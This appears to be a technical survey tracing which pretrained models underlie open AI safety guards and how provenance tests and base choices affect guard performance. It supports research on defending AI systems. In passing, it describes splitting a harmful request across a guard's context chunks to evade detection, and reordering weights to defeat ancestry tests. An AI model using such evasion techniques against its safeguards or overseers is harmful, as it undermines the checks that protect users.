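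Judging by the published sizes, IBM probably removed 12 of Granite 3.1 8B's 40 layers in total to make the 5B guard, leaving 28. Granite 3.1 8B has 8.17 billion weights, with about 199 million in each layer and another 200 million in its token embedding table. The guard has 5.78 billion, and the difference of 2.39 billion is the size of 12 layers.

IBM made its 5B guard by pruning Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, a finished guard, and retraining it on the same data, whereas Meta pruned Llama 4 Scout before giving it any safety training. The 5B guard therefore likely makes many of the same errors as the 8B guard, probably more than if the two shared only a pretraining run. IBM Research reports that the smaller model is 1.4 times as fast and no less accurate. At the time, it ranked third on GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, behind Granite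 Guardian 3.1 8B and 3.0 8B.

The other small guard derives from Granite 3B-A800M, a mixture-of-experts model, as Plowden (2025) explains in *IBM Granite 3.2*. According to NVIDIA, mixture-of-experts layers replace the feedforward blocks in IBM's dense models. Each layer of Granite 3B-A800M has 40 experts, and the router selects eight per token, whereas Llama 4 Scout's selects one. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that only 800 million of the model's 3 billion weights are active at a time. IBM had less reason than Meta to delete the experts to save memory, because its whole model is about a thirty-sixth the size of Scout.

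Dense Granite models have no router and no separate experts, so this guard almost certainly belongs to a third pretraining run.

### Was Granite 4 a new pretraining run?

Granite Guardian 4.1 is fine-tuned from Granite 4.1 8B and directly replaces Granite Guardian 3.3 8B, according to IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models*. IBM trained the Granite 4.1 models from scratch in five phases, according to its *Granite 4.1 LLMs*.

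IBM's statement is important because the dimensions of Granite 3.0 8B and Granite 4.1 8B alone could easily suggest that IBM had continued training the older model. Both have 40 layers, represent each token with 4,096 numbers and have 12,800 units in each feedforward block.

Granite 4.0, which came between them, was almost certainly pretrained separately too. IBM describes it as a hybrid of transformer and Mamba layers. A transformer layer lets each token draw directly on earlier ones, while a Mamba layer carries forward a running summary of the text, which takes less memory. Granite 4.1 went back to using only transformer layers. IBM seems not to have built a version of its main guard on Granite 4.0, since the guard's version 4.1 directly replaced 3.3.

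Granite Guardian 4.1 appears to be the latest release, and IBM presents it as the company's guard on its *Granite trust, safety and security* page. Upgrading to it changes the pretrained model the guard is built on, as does moving to Llama Guard 4.

### Samsung's guard on Granite

Like IBM, Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT company, has published a guard built on Granite. SGuard-v1 (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) is based on the instruction-tuned Granite 3.3 2B and consists of two models. ContentFilter checks for harmful prompts and replies, using the same MLCommons hazard list as Llama Guard 3, and JailbreakFilter checks for 60 types of attack on the assistant. SGuard-v1 probably shares a pretraining run with IBM's own 2B guards.

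Lee and colleagues note that Granite 3.3 2B supports 12 languages. Some evidence suggests that a guard can benefit from a multilingual base model even without multilingual safety data. IBM trained Granite Guardian only on English, yet it also performed well on GuardBench's French, German, Italian and Spanish tests. Prasanna Sattigeri, who led the project at IBM, credits the underlying Granite model's multilingual ability. The Qwen Team gives the same explanation for Qwen3Guard's results in less common languages. IBM still warns in its documentation that it trained and tested Granite Guardian only in English.

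### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with about 20 and 120 billion weights. Both are fine-tuned from gpt-oss, the open-weight reasoning models OpenAI had published two months earlier. The gpt-oss models use mixture-of-experts layers, so the smaller one activates only 3.6 billion weights per token and the larger one 5.1 billion. They also differ in depth (24 and 36 layers) and in the number of experts per layer (32 and 128), so the two guards probably come from separate pretraining runs. OpenAI released only the gpt-oss models it had already trained to follow requests and reason, so outsiders can't examine the pretrained checkpoints behind either guard.

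gpt-oss-safeguard differs from most guards mainly in having no built-in list of harms, so the operator has to write the policy. The guard reads the policy together with the text, reasons about how the rules apply, and gives its verdict. Kakao's guard, for comparison, outputs a single token, either "safe" or the code for one of its fixed categories. Llama Guard's categories appear in its prompt, so an operator can edit them, but Meta trained the guard mainly on its own list.

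Suppose a ticket marketplace wants to block offers above face value, which the usual harm lists don't cover. It can write the rule in a paragraph and add an exception for charity auctions the next day, without changing the model's weights. However, the model's written reasoning takes time, and a vague policy can lead to inconsistent verdicts. DynaGuard, CoPE and recent versions of Granite Guardian also accept an operator's rules, as OpenAI's guard does.

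The lack of a default policy makes test scores harder to interpret. *AprielGuard* reports that ServiceNow had to supply its own categories and policy to test the 20B guard. Other teams' results differ sharply. Wu and colleagues measured an F1 of 87.0 on prompts, the sixth best of 18 guards. But *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports that the 20B guard caught only 24.9% of unsafe texts, ranking it thirteenth of 14.

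Part of the gap probably comes from what the second test counts as unsafe. Nearly three quarters of its unsafe texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text fragments. Harsh and colleagues labelled a fragment unsafe if an automatic toxicity score was above 0.5. The guard caught 61% of the texts about suicide and self-harm but under 9% of those labelled as profanity. Policies differ on whether swearing is allowed, so a guard could miss most of it and still do what its operator wants. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the guard also missed almost two thirds of the violent texts, while nine of the other ten guards built on language models caught at least 80% of them.

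### ShieldLM and other guards on Chinese models

ShieldLM, which researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing released in 2024, has four versions, each built on a different model family. According to the checkpoint names, the bases are ChatGLM3 6B from Zhipu AI, InternLM2 7B from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Baichuan2 13B from Baichuan, and first-generation Qwen 14B from Alibaba. The names are good evidence of the family but don't show how the researchers trained each version. If the names are right, an operator who reports using "ShieldLM" has not identified which of the four families the guard is built on.

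The InternLM2 version may share its base with the later version of MD-Judge. Harsh and colleagues list InternLM2 as MD-Judge's base, which is consistent with that guard's name. One version of BingoGuard uses Microsoft's Phi-3, another less common base.

### Two Korean guards on Kanana

Kakao's Kanana Safeguard is trained mainly for Korean. *Kanana Safeguard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes an 8-billion-parameter version that covers seven categories of harmful content, from hate to misinformation, and another version for legal risks. Only the 8-billion-parameter version can also judge an assistant's replies. It is almost certainly built on Kakao's Kanana 8B, because the name, size and language match and Kakao pretrained that model itself.

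According to its model card, *K-SafeGuard* from MarkrAI, another Korean developer, is built on Kakao's instruction-tuned Kanana 1.5 8B and checks for harmful prompts, refusals and harmful replies in one pass, as WildGuard does. MarkrAI argues that most Korean guards learned from translated English data and so block harmless Korean expressions. For example, *mayak gimbap* literally means "drug gimbap", but it is a name for rice rolls that people find addictively good. A model pretrained on a lot of Korean text is more likely to have been trained on examples of the phrase as the name of a food.

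Kanana Safeguard and K-SafeGuard belong to the same family, but they may not share a pretraining run. That depends on whether Kakao made Kanana 1.5 8B by continuing from the earlier 8B model.

### Who pretrains the base of their own guard?

Among the publishers of guards from 2025 and 2026 covered so far, Meta, Google, Alibaba, Mistral, IBM and OpenAI pretrained the base models for their own guards, and Kakao almost certainly did too. NVIDIA also pretrains language models, but its recent guards, like ServiceNow's AprielGuard, are built on models that other companies pretrained.

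### How encoders learn

The guards described so far start from text generators. During pretraining, a generator predicts each token from the tokens before it, so its vector for a word can't reflect anything that comes later. An encoder uses the text on both sides. In the question "How do I kill a Python process?", an encoder's vector for "kill" can reflect "process", while a generator can combine the two words only in later vectors, such as the one for the question mark.

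An encoder can't learn by predicting the next token, because it would already have that token in its input. BERT, an influential early encoder from Google, instead learned to fill in hidden words. DeBERTaV3, a Microsoft encoder that several guards use, learned from a task called replaced-token detection, which Stepanov and Smechov (2026) mention in *Opir*. It works in three steps:

1. The training software hides some tokens in a text.
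2. A small helper network fills each gap with a plausible token, which may or may not be the original.
3. The main network estimates, for every token, the probability that it is a replacement.

The loss for a text is

L = −Σ [rᵢ log dᵢ + (1 − rᵢ) log(1 − dᵢ)]

where the sum runs over all tokens, rᵢ is 1 if token i is a replacement and 0 if it is original, and dᵢ is the network's estimated probability of a replacement. Suppose the original sentence is "the patient called the doctor" and the helper changes "doctor" to "lawyer". If the main network gives "lawyer" a probability of 0.8 of being a replacement, that token adds 0.22 to the loss, using natural logarithms. If it gives only 0.1, the token adds 2.30. The network also learns from the four unchanged words, whereas BERT's training provides a signal only at the positions selected for prediction.

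After pretraining, developers discard the helper and attach a classification head to the main network.

### Which encoders are beneath the guards?

| Guard | Publisher | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M | Meta | mDeBERTaV3 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M | Meta | DeBERTa-xsmall |
| Opir-multitask-large | Knowledgator and Wordcab | DeBERTaV3 |
| Opir-multitask-multilang | Knowledgator and Wordcab | mDeBERTaV3 |
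| Opir-edge | Knowledgator and Wordcab | Ettin |
| Opir-edge-multilang | Knowledgator and Wordcab | mmBERT |
| GLiGuard | Fastino | Probably DeBERTaV3 |

*AprielGuard* identifies the base of the 86M version of Llama Prompt Guard 2 as mDeBERTa-base, the multilingual version of Microsoft's encoder, which covers about 100 languages. The 86 million figure counts only the weights in the network's layers. The encoder's table of 250,000 tokens adds about 190 million, so the model takes up more memory than 86 million weights would. The guard classifies prompts as benign or malicious, and "malicious" means an attempt to manipulate the assistant. An operator would need another guard to catch a plain question about making a bomb, which is harmful but not manipulative.

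Opir is a family of guards from two companies, Knowledgator and Wordcab. Stepanov and Smechov built it on GLiClass, a design that encodes the candidate labels and the text together and scores all the labels in one pass. The larger models can choose labels from a list of 996, and the operator can supply different ones at run time. The small "edge" versions only classify text as safe or unsafe. Their encoders, Ettin and mmBERT, come from Johns Hopkins University and share no weights with Microsoft's encoders.

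Opir-multitask-multilang and the 86M Prompt Guard almost certainly start from the same checkpoint, because Microsoft published mDeBERTaV3 in only one size. An operator could therefore combine a "Llama" guard with a guard from two small companies and still rely on a single pretraining run. The two guards do somewhat different jobs, which may reduce the overlap in their errors.

GLiGuard's encoder is harder to identify. Stepanov and Smechov describe the guard as a 300-million-parameter classifier based on GLiNER2, a general tool for extracting information from text. DeBERTaV3 is the most likely encoder because the original GLiNER used it, but GLiNER is a way of arranging labels and text that can work with other encoders.

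IBM also publishes an unusually small guard under the Granite name, Granite-Guardian-HAP-38M, which detects hate, abuse and profanity. It has 38 million weights, while the smallest Granite 3 language model has about a billion, so it can't be a fine-tuned copy of one of those models.

### What small encoder guards give up

Encoder guards are fast. Opir's encoder models typically classify a text of 1,024 tokens in less than 30 milliseconds, and the smallest takes less than 10. Stepanov and Smechov also report that Opir matches or beats the strongest open guards on most of their test datasets, so an encoder doesn't have to be much less accurate on ordinary moderation.

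Encoders are commonly limited in how much text they can process. Llama Prompt Guard 2 accepts 512 tokens at a time. To test it on longer texts, ServiceNow cut them into overlapping pieces and used the highest score from any piece. This works if one piece contains the whole attack, but some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking fragments and ask the assistant to join them. If the fragments fall into different pieces, the guard never processes the whole request at once. Opir's developers trained it on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, which makes the problem less severe.

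Many encoder guards also cover a narrower range of harms. Harsh and colleagues tested EthicalEye, a 270-million-weight guard built on the multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa. It caught 92% of profanity and 90% of harassment, more than any other guard in the comparison, but only 19% of violent texts and 22% of health misinformation. MetaHateBERT, built on BERT, caught 16% of all unsafe texts, partly because it was designed to detect hate speech and the test covered other harms too. (The "Meta" in its name refers to a combined dataset, not the company.) The training data of these guards may explain their weaknesses better than the encoder, since Opir also uses encoders and covers many more harms.

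Encoder guards are also less suited to long written policies. An operator can give Opir a new label such as "ticket resale", but a label has little room for exceptions, and Opir can't write out its reasoning for someone to check.

The speed advantage doesn't always justify these limits. Stepanov and Smechov argue that guards built on text generators rarely shrink below a billion weights without a significant loss of accuracy. Qwen3Guard is a counterexample, as its 0.6B version had an F1 of 85.5 on prompts in tests by Wu and colleagues, only 3 points below the 8B version. It would still usually need more computation than Opir's smallest models. IBM recommends using both kinds of guard: the main Granite Guardian models for monitoring and spot checks, and smaller ones such as HAP-38M where cost or delay is more tightly limited.

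## How can a guard's ancestry be checked?

Most of the lineages traced so far rely on what developers have published about their own guards, and some of those statements leave the base model unclear. Researchers have also developed tests that compare models directly, by their weights or by the text they produce.

### Ranking the published evidence

| Evidence, strongest first | What it can show | Main weakness |
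|---|---|---|
| Developer's paper | The direct base and each later step | "Base model" may refer to more than one checkpoint |
| Model card and its base-model field | The direct base, often by exact name | The publisher fills it in by hand |
| Configuration and tokenizer files | Which bases are impossible | Separate pretraining runs can share a design |
| Licence | Sometimes the family | Many families use the same licence |
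| Another team's paper | A possible base to look into | Copying errors and loose names |

A developer's paper is the best source for checking a guard's ancestry because it usually describes the whole procedure, so a reader can check one step against another. Tracing AprielGuard to Mistral still required two ServiceNow reports.

Model cards are shorter than papers but often more exact. On Hugging Face, where most developers publish their weights, a card can include a field that names the base model. This field can conflict with the paper, as it does for the smallest Qwen3Guard. LoRA adapters are better evidence, because the usual training software automatically writes the base model's name into the adapter's configuration file. An adapter also works properly only on the weights it was trained with, so users would soon notice a wrong entry. Zentropi published CoPE-A as a LoRA adapter.

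Configuration and tokenizer files give the number of layers, the length of the vectors and the vocabulary. They are better at ruling bases out than at confirming them. Qwen3 has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and Gemma 3 one of about 262,000, so these files should be enough to tell which of the two a 4-billion-weight guard came from. But matching files prove little. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compared 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B, and these went back to six separate pretraining runs. (This is a Stanford team, not the one that built GuardReasoner-Omni.)

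A guard's licence can indicate its model family when that family has its own licence terms, as Llama does. Apache 2.0 is much less informative, since Qwen3Guard, Shieldstral and CoPE-B all use it but belong to three different families.

### What does "Llama" in a name show?

Meta's licences also affect what developers call their models. The Llama 2 licence has no naming rule. The Llama 3 licence requires anyone who distributes a model made with Llama 3 to begin its name with "Llama 3". The Llama 3.1 licence requires only "Llama" at the start of the name, but it also applies to models trained or improved with Llama's outputs.

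A name that begins with "Llama" is weak evidence that a guard is built on Llama weights. Under the 3.1 licence, a team that fine-tuned a Qwen model on text generated by Llama 3.1 would also have to start the model's name with "Llama". Meta uses the name for Llama Prompt Guard 2, which is built on Microsoft's encoders.

The absence of "Llama" from a guard's name is even weaker evidence of its ancestry. NVIDIA's first Aegis guards descend from Llama 2, whose licence didn't require the word in the names of derived models. Developers also shorten names in papers and announcements. The full name of NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard v3 starts with "llama-3_1", but the short name leaves this out.

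### Errors in other teams' descriptions

Papers that compare guards often describe their bases in a table or a line of text, and these descriptions are sometimes wrong. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes Llama Guard 3 8B as built on "LLaMA-3-8B", but according to Meta's card the base is Llama 3.1 8B. The mistake is easy to make, because the Meta report that *RSafe* cites for this guard calls the 3.1 models Llama 3. Read literally, the description would mean that Llama Guard 3 has the same base as Llama Guard 2. *RSafe* makes this error even though it reproduces the guard's F1 and false positive rate correctly.

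In another table, Zheng and colleagues shorten the guard's name to "LlamaGuard-8B", which could mean either Llama Guard 2 or Llama Guard 3. Their paper is much better evidence for the ancestry of their own guard, RSafe, which they trained from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

The name Aegis causes a similar problem. Choi and colleagues cite NVIDIA's papers on both generations of Aegis for what they call Aegis-Guard, but the two guards they tested have 7 billion weights each and belong to the first generation. Aegis 2.0 is built on Llama 3.1, so a reader who applied the 7B entry to it would trace it to the wrong pretraining run.

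Some papers don't name the guards they test. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) compares its own method with four guards called only Guard A, B, C and D, so readers can't trace the ancestry of the guards behind those scores.

Second-hand descriptions are still useful when the developer's own account is missing, especially if several agree. Choi et al. and Chakrabarti et al. both say that WildGuard is built on Mistral 7B v0.3. Their agreement makes this more likely to be true, though one team may have relied on the other or both on the same source.

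### A test on the weights

Two language models always differ by some amount, so the distance between their weights means little without something to compare it with. Zhu and colleagues found a comparison in the structure of the network. In many language models, each layer has a feedforward block that computes

f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

where x is the input, G, U and D are weight matrices, σ is a simple function applied to each number, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden unit in the block consists of one row of G, the same row of U and the matching column of D. Swapping two units in all three matrices leaves the output unchanged, because the block adds up the contributions of all its units and the order of a sum doesn't matter.

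The order of a model's units is arbitrary, because the starting weights are random and ordinary training treats all the units alike. If two developers train models independently, unit 17 in one model is no more likely to resemble unit 17 in the other than it is to resemble unit 4,000. Shuffling one model's units should therefore not systematically change how similar the models are. But if one developer fine-tuned the other's model, the units are still in the same order, so shuffling separates thousands of matching pairs.

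The test has four steps:

1. Measure the similarity of the two models, for example by the distance between their weights.
2. Make T copies of the first model, each with its units shuffled at random.
3. Measure the similarity of each copy to the second model.
4. Count the copies that are at least as similar to the second model as the original is.

The result is a p-value:

p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar) / (1 + T)

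Zhu and colleagues used T = 99. If none of the 99 copies is as similar as the original, p is 1/100, or 0.01, the lowest possible value. For Llama 2 7B and the first Llama 7B, which Meta trained separately, 97 copies were at least as similar as the original, so p was 98/100, or 0.98.

For independent models, every value from 0.01 to 1 is equally likely. The 21 models form 210 pairs, of which 141 are unrelated, so one or two of those 141 should reach 0.01 by chance. More copies would allow lower values, but each copy requires comparing billions of weights again.

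Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a faster version. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, using each unit only once, and then checks whether the pairs follow the original order. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference between the positions of two paired units. Suppose a block has five units. If each is paired with the unit in the same position, every d is zero and r is 1. If units 1 to 5 are paired with units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 26 and r is −0.3. Real blocks have thousands of units, so even a modest correlation would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The test turns each block's correlation into a p-value and combines the p-values from all the blocks.

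| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | p, shuffled copies | p, paired units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | No | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The tests identified all 69 related pairs among the 21 models. Llemma was the hardest case in the table because its developers started from Code Llama, which was built on Llama 2. The two rounds of further training covered about 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2's pretraining.

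Zhu and colleagues also tried to produce false alarms. They trained two models with the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They ran four tests on the pair at each of four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many tests.

The test found no sign of shared weights between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B (p = 0.57), which supports the view that Meta pretrained the two generations separately. It did link Miqu 70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2 70B.

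### Comparing models of different sizes

The basic test requires two models with the same layer sizes, and anyone could defeat it by shuffling a model's units before publishing it. For these cases, Zhu and colleagues have another version that pairs the two models' units twice, once by the values they produce through G and once by the values they produce through U. Reordering the units has to move each unit's rows in G and U together, so the two pairings should still agree if the models are related. This version doesn't give exact p-values, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values for unrelated models should be.

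The team used this version to compare individual layers of Llama 3.1 8B with those of Llama 3.2 3B and 1B, which Meta made by pruning the 8B model. They identified which 8B layer each layer in the smaller models came from. The 3B model keeps 8,192 of the original 14,336 units in each feedforward block. In the first block, the units it kept were spread throughout the original block rather than taken from the first 8,192 positions.

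This independently supports part of Llama Guard 3 1B's lineage, because the guard is built directly on Llama 3.2 1B. It also shows that the connection was still detectable after Meta's long training of the pruned models.

The method can also find partial copying. StripedHyena-Nous 7B has a different architecture from Mistral 7B, but the comparison suggests that the two models share token embeddings and some attention matrices.

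### Tests that use only outputs

A tester who can't download a model's weights has to rely on its answers, but directly comparing two models' answers is an unreliable way to check ancestry. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama's next-token predictions differed more from Llama 2's than Amber's or the first Llama's did, even though Code Llama is the only one of the three that descends from Llama 2.

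*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares the suspected parent with control models that are known not to be the parent. The test gives all of these models and the model under test the same random prompts, then counts how often the suspected parent and each control produce the same next token as the model under test. It identifies the suspect as the parent only if the suspect matches significantly more often than every control does.

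Suppose a suspect agrees on 40% of 3,000 prompts and the closest control on 30%. The ten-point gap is about eight standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the suspect agreed on only 31%, the gap would be less than one standard error, and the test would not identify the suspect as the parent.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80% to 90% of the true parents, and 90% to 95% of the parents it identified were correct. When the tester named a single suspect in advance, almost every positive result was correct. This is the usual situation for a guard, because its size and tokenizer normally leave few candidate parents.

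The choice of controls strongly affects the results. With only four controls picked at random, 55% of positive results were correct in one set of models and fewer than 10% in another, more varied set. Two medical models may agree because both learned medical language, and a general model is a poor control for that.

*PhyloLM* takes a different approach, borrowing a method that geneticists use to draw family trees. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) gave models 128 short fragments of text and sampled 32 continuations of each. They compared the first four characters of each continuation, because models with different tokenizers may divide the same word differently. The similarity of two models is

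S = ΣP₁P₂ / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²)

where P₁ and P₂ are the shares of each model's samples that begin with a given four characters, and the sums run over all beginnings and fragments. S is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the models never produce the same beginning. A standard algorithm then turns the similarities into a tree.

Yax and colleagues applied this method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. It recovered the correct tree for five descendants of Mistral 7B with public histories when it used mathematical text. When it used fragments of code, it got the branches right but misplaced the root. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear groups, while OPT, Pythia and some Falcon models were mixed together, probably because their developers all used text from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The paper doesn't give an overall accuracy rate for ancestry.

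*TokenPrint* (2026) compares the tokens that models rank as most likely on 250 factual prompts. Models trained separately on identical data had an average similarity of 0.48, while models fine-tuned from the same base averaged 0.39. Correcting for vocabulary lowered these averages to 0.35 and 0.33, so the separately trained models still scored slightly higher. A high score may therefore mean that two models were trained on the same text, not that they share weights.

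The method in *TokenPrint* is better at producing a shortlist of possible base models than at identifying the correct one. Across five models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on answers from its R1 model, it ranked the correct base first for one model and second for the other four.

### What defeats the tests?

Pruning can defeat some ancestry tests without removing all the evidence of ancestry. It causes problems for many methods because it changes the size of the matrices they compare. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that heavy structured pruning made two weight-based methods fail and substantially weakened two others, ProFlingo and LLMMap. Its own method, which compares patterns of attention, gave similarities of at least 0.98 for every pruned model. *SELF* (2025), which compares mathematical properties of the weight matrices, also recognised pruned versions of Llama 2 7B.

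Adding layers causes similar difficulties. *FNF* (2026) examines Solar 10.7B, whose developers expanded Mistral 7B from 32 layers to 48. The paper's method identified the models' common origin, but CKA, an older measure of similarity, did not. AprielGuard's ancestry includes an expansion of this kind followed by a reduction, so it would be a hard case for any test.

Long further training is a bigger problem for output tests than for weight tests. Llemma and the pruned Llama 3.2 models were still recognisable from their weights after further training on hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy fine-tuning can change a model's answers so much that their output test misses the parent. Weight tests also vary in robustness. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that one, ICS, worked on most models but was unstable on OLMo 2 7B.

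A student model distilled from a teacher shares no weights with it if the two were initialised separately, and Zhu and colleagues count such a student as independent of its teacher. By this definition, the three sizes of Gemma 2 are independent if Google started each from its own random weights, even though it distilled the largest into the other two. Tests that compare outputs could wrongly identify the teacher as the student's parent, because the student learned to produce similar text.

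A developer can also deliberately hide a model's origin. *FNF* points out that reordering or rescaling the weights is enough to defeat a direct comparison. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text replies from the suspect model, but it assumes nobody has altered those replies to evade the test. Nikolić and colleagues make a similar assumption.

### Has anyone tested a guard?

No published study appears to have tested an open guard's ancestry. Zhu et al., Nikolić et al. and Yax et al. mainly tested general models and versions adapted to subjects such as code, mathematics or medicine. The result for Llama 3.2 1B confirms a link between two general models, but the claim that Llama Guard 3 1B was built on Llama 3.2 1B still depends on Meta's model card.

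Weight tests should work well on most guards. Llemma's ancestry was still easy to identify after further training on more than 20,000 times as many tokens as were used to fine-tune the first Llama Guard. Most open guards also have the same layer sizes as their bases, so even the basic test would apply.

Output tests are less suitable. A guard that has learned to answer "safe" or "unsafe" may no longer continue ordinary text as its base does. Qwen3Guard-Stream, UniGuard and the encoder guards produce scores instead of text, so methods that compare written continuations don't work on them.

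The weight test of Zhu and colleagues can't distinguish a parent from a sibling, so Llama Guard 3 8B would test as related to both the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version. For a guard made with LoRA, subtracting the suspected base's weights from the guard's should show whether that base is the correct one. If it is, each difference is the product BA, whose rank (the number of independent directions in a matrix) can't exceed the small number r that the developers chose, apart from rounding errors. Subtracting the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from those of Nemotron Safety Guard v3 should give differences of this kind. With the pretrained version, the differences would also include everything that Meta changed during instruction tuning, and their rank would probably be much higher.

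## How much does the choice of base change a guard's performance?

For ordinary moderation of prompts and replies, changing the base usually changes a guard's F1 by a few points, while changing the training data can change it by ten points or more. The evidence comes from base swaps, in which one team trains several bases on the same data, and from comparisons of guards that share a base but were trained on different data, usually by different publishers.

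### The same training data on different bases

PolyGuard provides one of the cleaner comparisons between bases, because Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B, which are close in size, with LoRA on the same examples. On the team's own test in 17 languages, the Qwen version scored an F1 of 87.1 on prompts and 74.1 on replies, and the Ministral version scored 86.0 and 73.8. The team ran each evaluation only once, so a one-point difference could be noise. The version built on Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 83.8 on prompts but only 66.8 on replies.

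The gap was wider on a collection of unsafe texts that the company Patronus AI had used to test guards. The Qwen version caught 81.3% of them on average and the Ministral version 77.3%, with differences of about ten points on Ukrainian and Thai texts. But when Kumar and colleagues left out the translated examples and trained only on real conversations with chatbots, the Ministral version caught more, 85.8% to the Qwen version's 82.3%. The same change cut both versions' average F1 on the team's own test by about 20 points. Across the team's three mixtures of training data and three groups of tests, replacing Qwen2.5 7B with Ministral 8B never changed an average score by more than four points.

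Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *BingoGuard*, trained three base models on 54,897 examples, including harmful replies written at several levels of severity. Their main guard, built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, has an average F1 score of 83.3 over nine public tests, compared with 81.8 for the version built on Microsoft's Phi-3 mini. Phi-3 mini is less than half the size of the Llama model, so size alone could explain the gap. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the effect of changing the base on the team's own test. The effect is 3.3 points in the text and 1.6 in a table, but the scores in that table differ by 2.8.

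Yin and colleagues also replaced the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version, which changed the results by at most 0.3 points. Guards built on different versions of the model are therefore easier to compare than they might seem.

*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares three bases for DuoGuard, all trained on the same data. Average F1 on six English tests rose with model size, regardless of family: 74.9 for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 75.7 for Llama 3.2 1B and 76.2 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. To expand the training data, the team had a generator write new examples in four languages and added the ones that a classifier got wrong. That classifier was the Qwen2.5 0.5B model, so if the data favoured either family, it was probably Qwen.

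Training seems to remove most of the differences that bases start with. *ConsisGuard* (2026) applies one recipe to three models and gives their average scores on harmful prompts before and after:

| Base | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.6 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 37.4 | 76.6 |

The gap between the best and worst base shrank from 37 points to 4 after guard training, so a model's rank before that training poorly predicts how good its guard will be.

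### How much does size matter?

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares guards of different sizes built on closely related models, so differences between families affect the results less. The team started from Llama 3.1 8B and from Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which Meta had pruned from the 8B model. They trained each model on about 127,000 examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o, then trained it further on cases where its answers to the same prompt were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Averaged over detection of harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals, the F1 scores were 81.8 for the 1B guard, 82.5 for the 3B and 84.1 for the 8B.

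Changing the training had a larger effect than going from 1 to 8 billion weights. The 8B model averaged 67.5 when trained on the same source datasets without the written reasoning. That is unusually weak, since the same base scored 78.9 after training on WildGuard's data alone. The full recipe scored five points above even the higher of these two results, about twice the gain from the larger size.

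### When does the base matter more?

A base can matter more if training leaves it unchanged. *PGuard* tests the same small module on frozen copies of Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. With one module design, the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 versions had F1 scores of 82.4 and 82.2 on one measure of general safety, but 70.8 and 83.3 on text about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With another design, the gap on these subjects was 8.5 points. Qwen3.5 probably represents specialised knowledge that Qwen3 lacks, and a small module can't supply it. However, the developers separately chose which layers the module reads in each model, so the base may not account for the whole gap.

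The choice of base can also affect performance on unfamiliar tasks. *Trust No Tool* (2026) presents a guard that protects AI agents from untrustworthy tool output. Its developers fully fine-tuned six bases with the same input format and procedure for setting the cut-off. On the paper's overall measure, Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 84.2, Qwen3 8B 67.6 and Llama 3.1 8B 62.6. Meta's CWM scored only 39.0, despite having 32 billion weights.

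These differences are far larger than those in the tests of ordinary moderation, but they may not reflect the quality of the bases. The same training settings can suit one model and harm another, and the largest model came last, which suggests that this happened here. The guards also had trouble with kinds of tools absent from their training. Mistral's score fell to 56.9, and the Qwen and Llama guards scored lower than a simple classifier based on word frequencies, which scored 50.3. The types of error also differed by base. The Mistral and Llamaguards blocked too many harmless actions, while the Qwen guards blocked fewer of them but let more attacks through.

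### The same base with different training data

Llama Guard 3 8B and the main BingoGuard both start from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and use the same prompt format. Yin and colleagues say the two guards differ only in their training data. Llama Guard 3 averages 71.3 over the nine public tests, 12 points below BingoGuard. That difference is about eight times as large as the one between BingoGuard's Llama and Phi-3 versions.

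Some of BingoGuard's lead probably arises because its training prompts come partly from the same collections as the tests, including WildGuard's data and BeaverTails. Llama Guard 3 was slightly ahead on OpenAI's moderation test, which is not among BingoGuard's listed sources. But BingoGuard led by 25 points on ToxicChat, which is also not among them, so overlap with the training data can't easily explain that lead.

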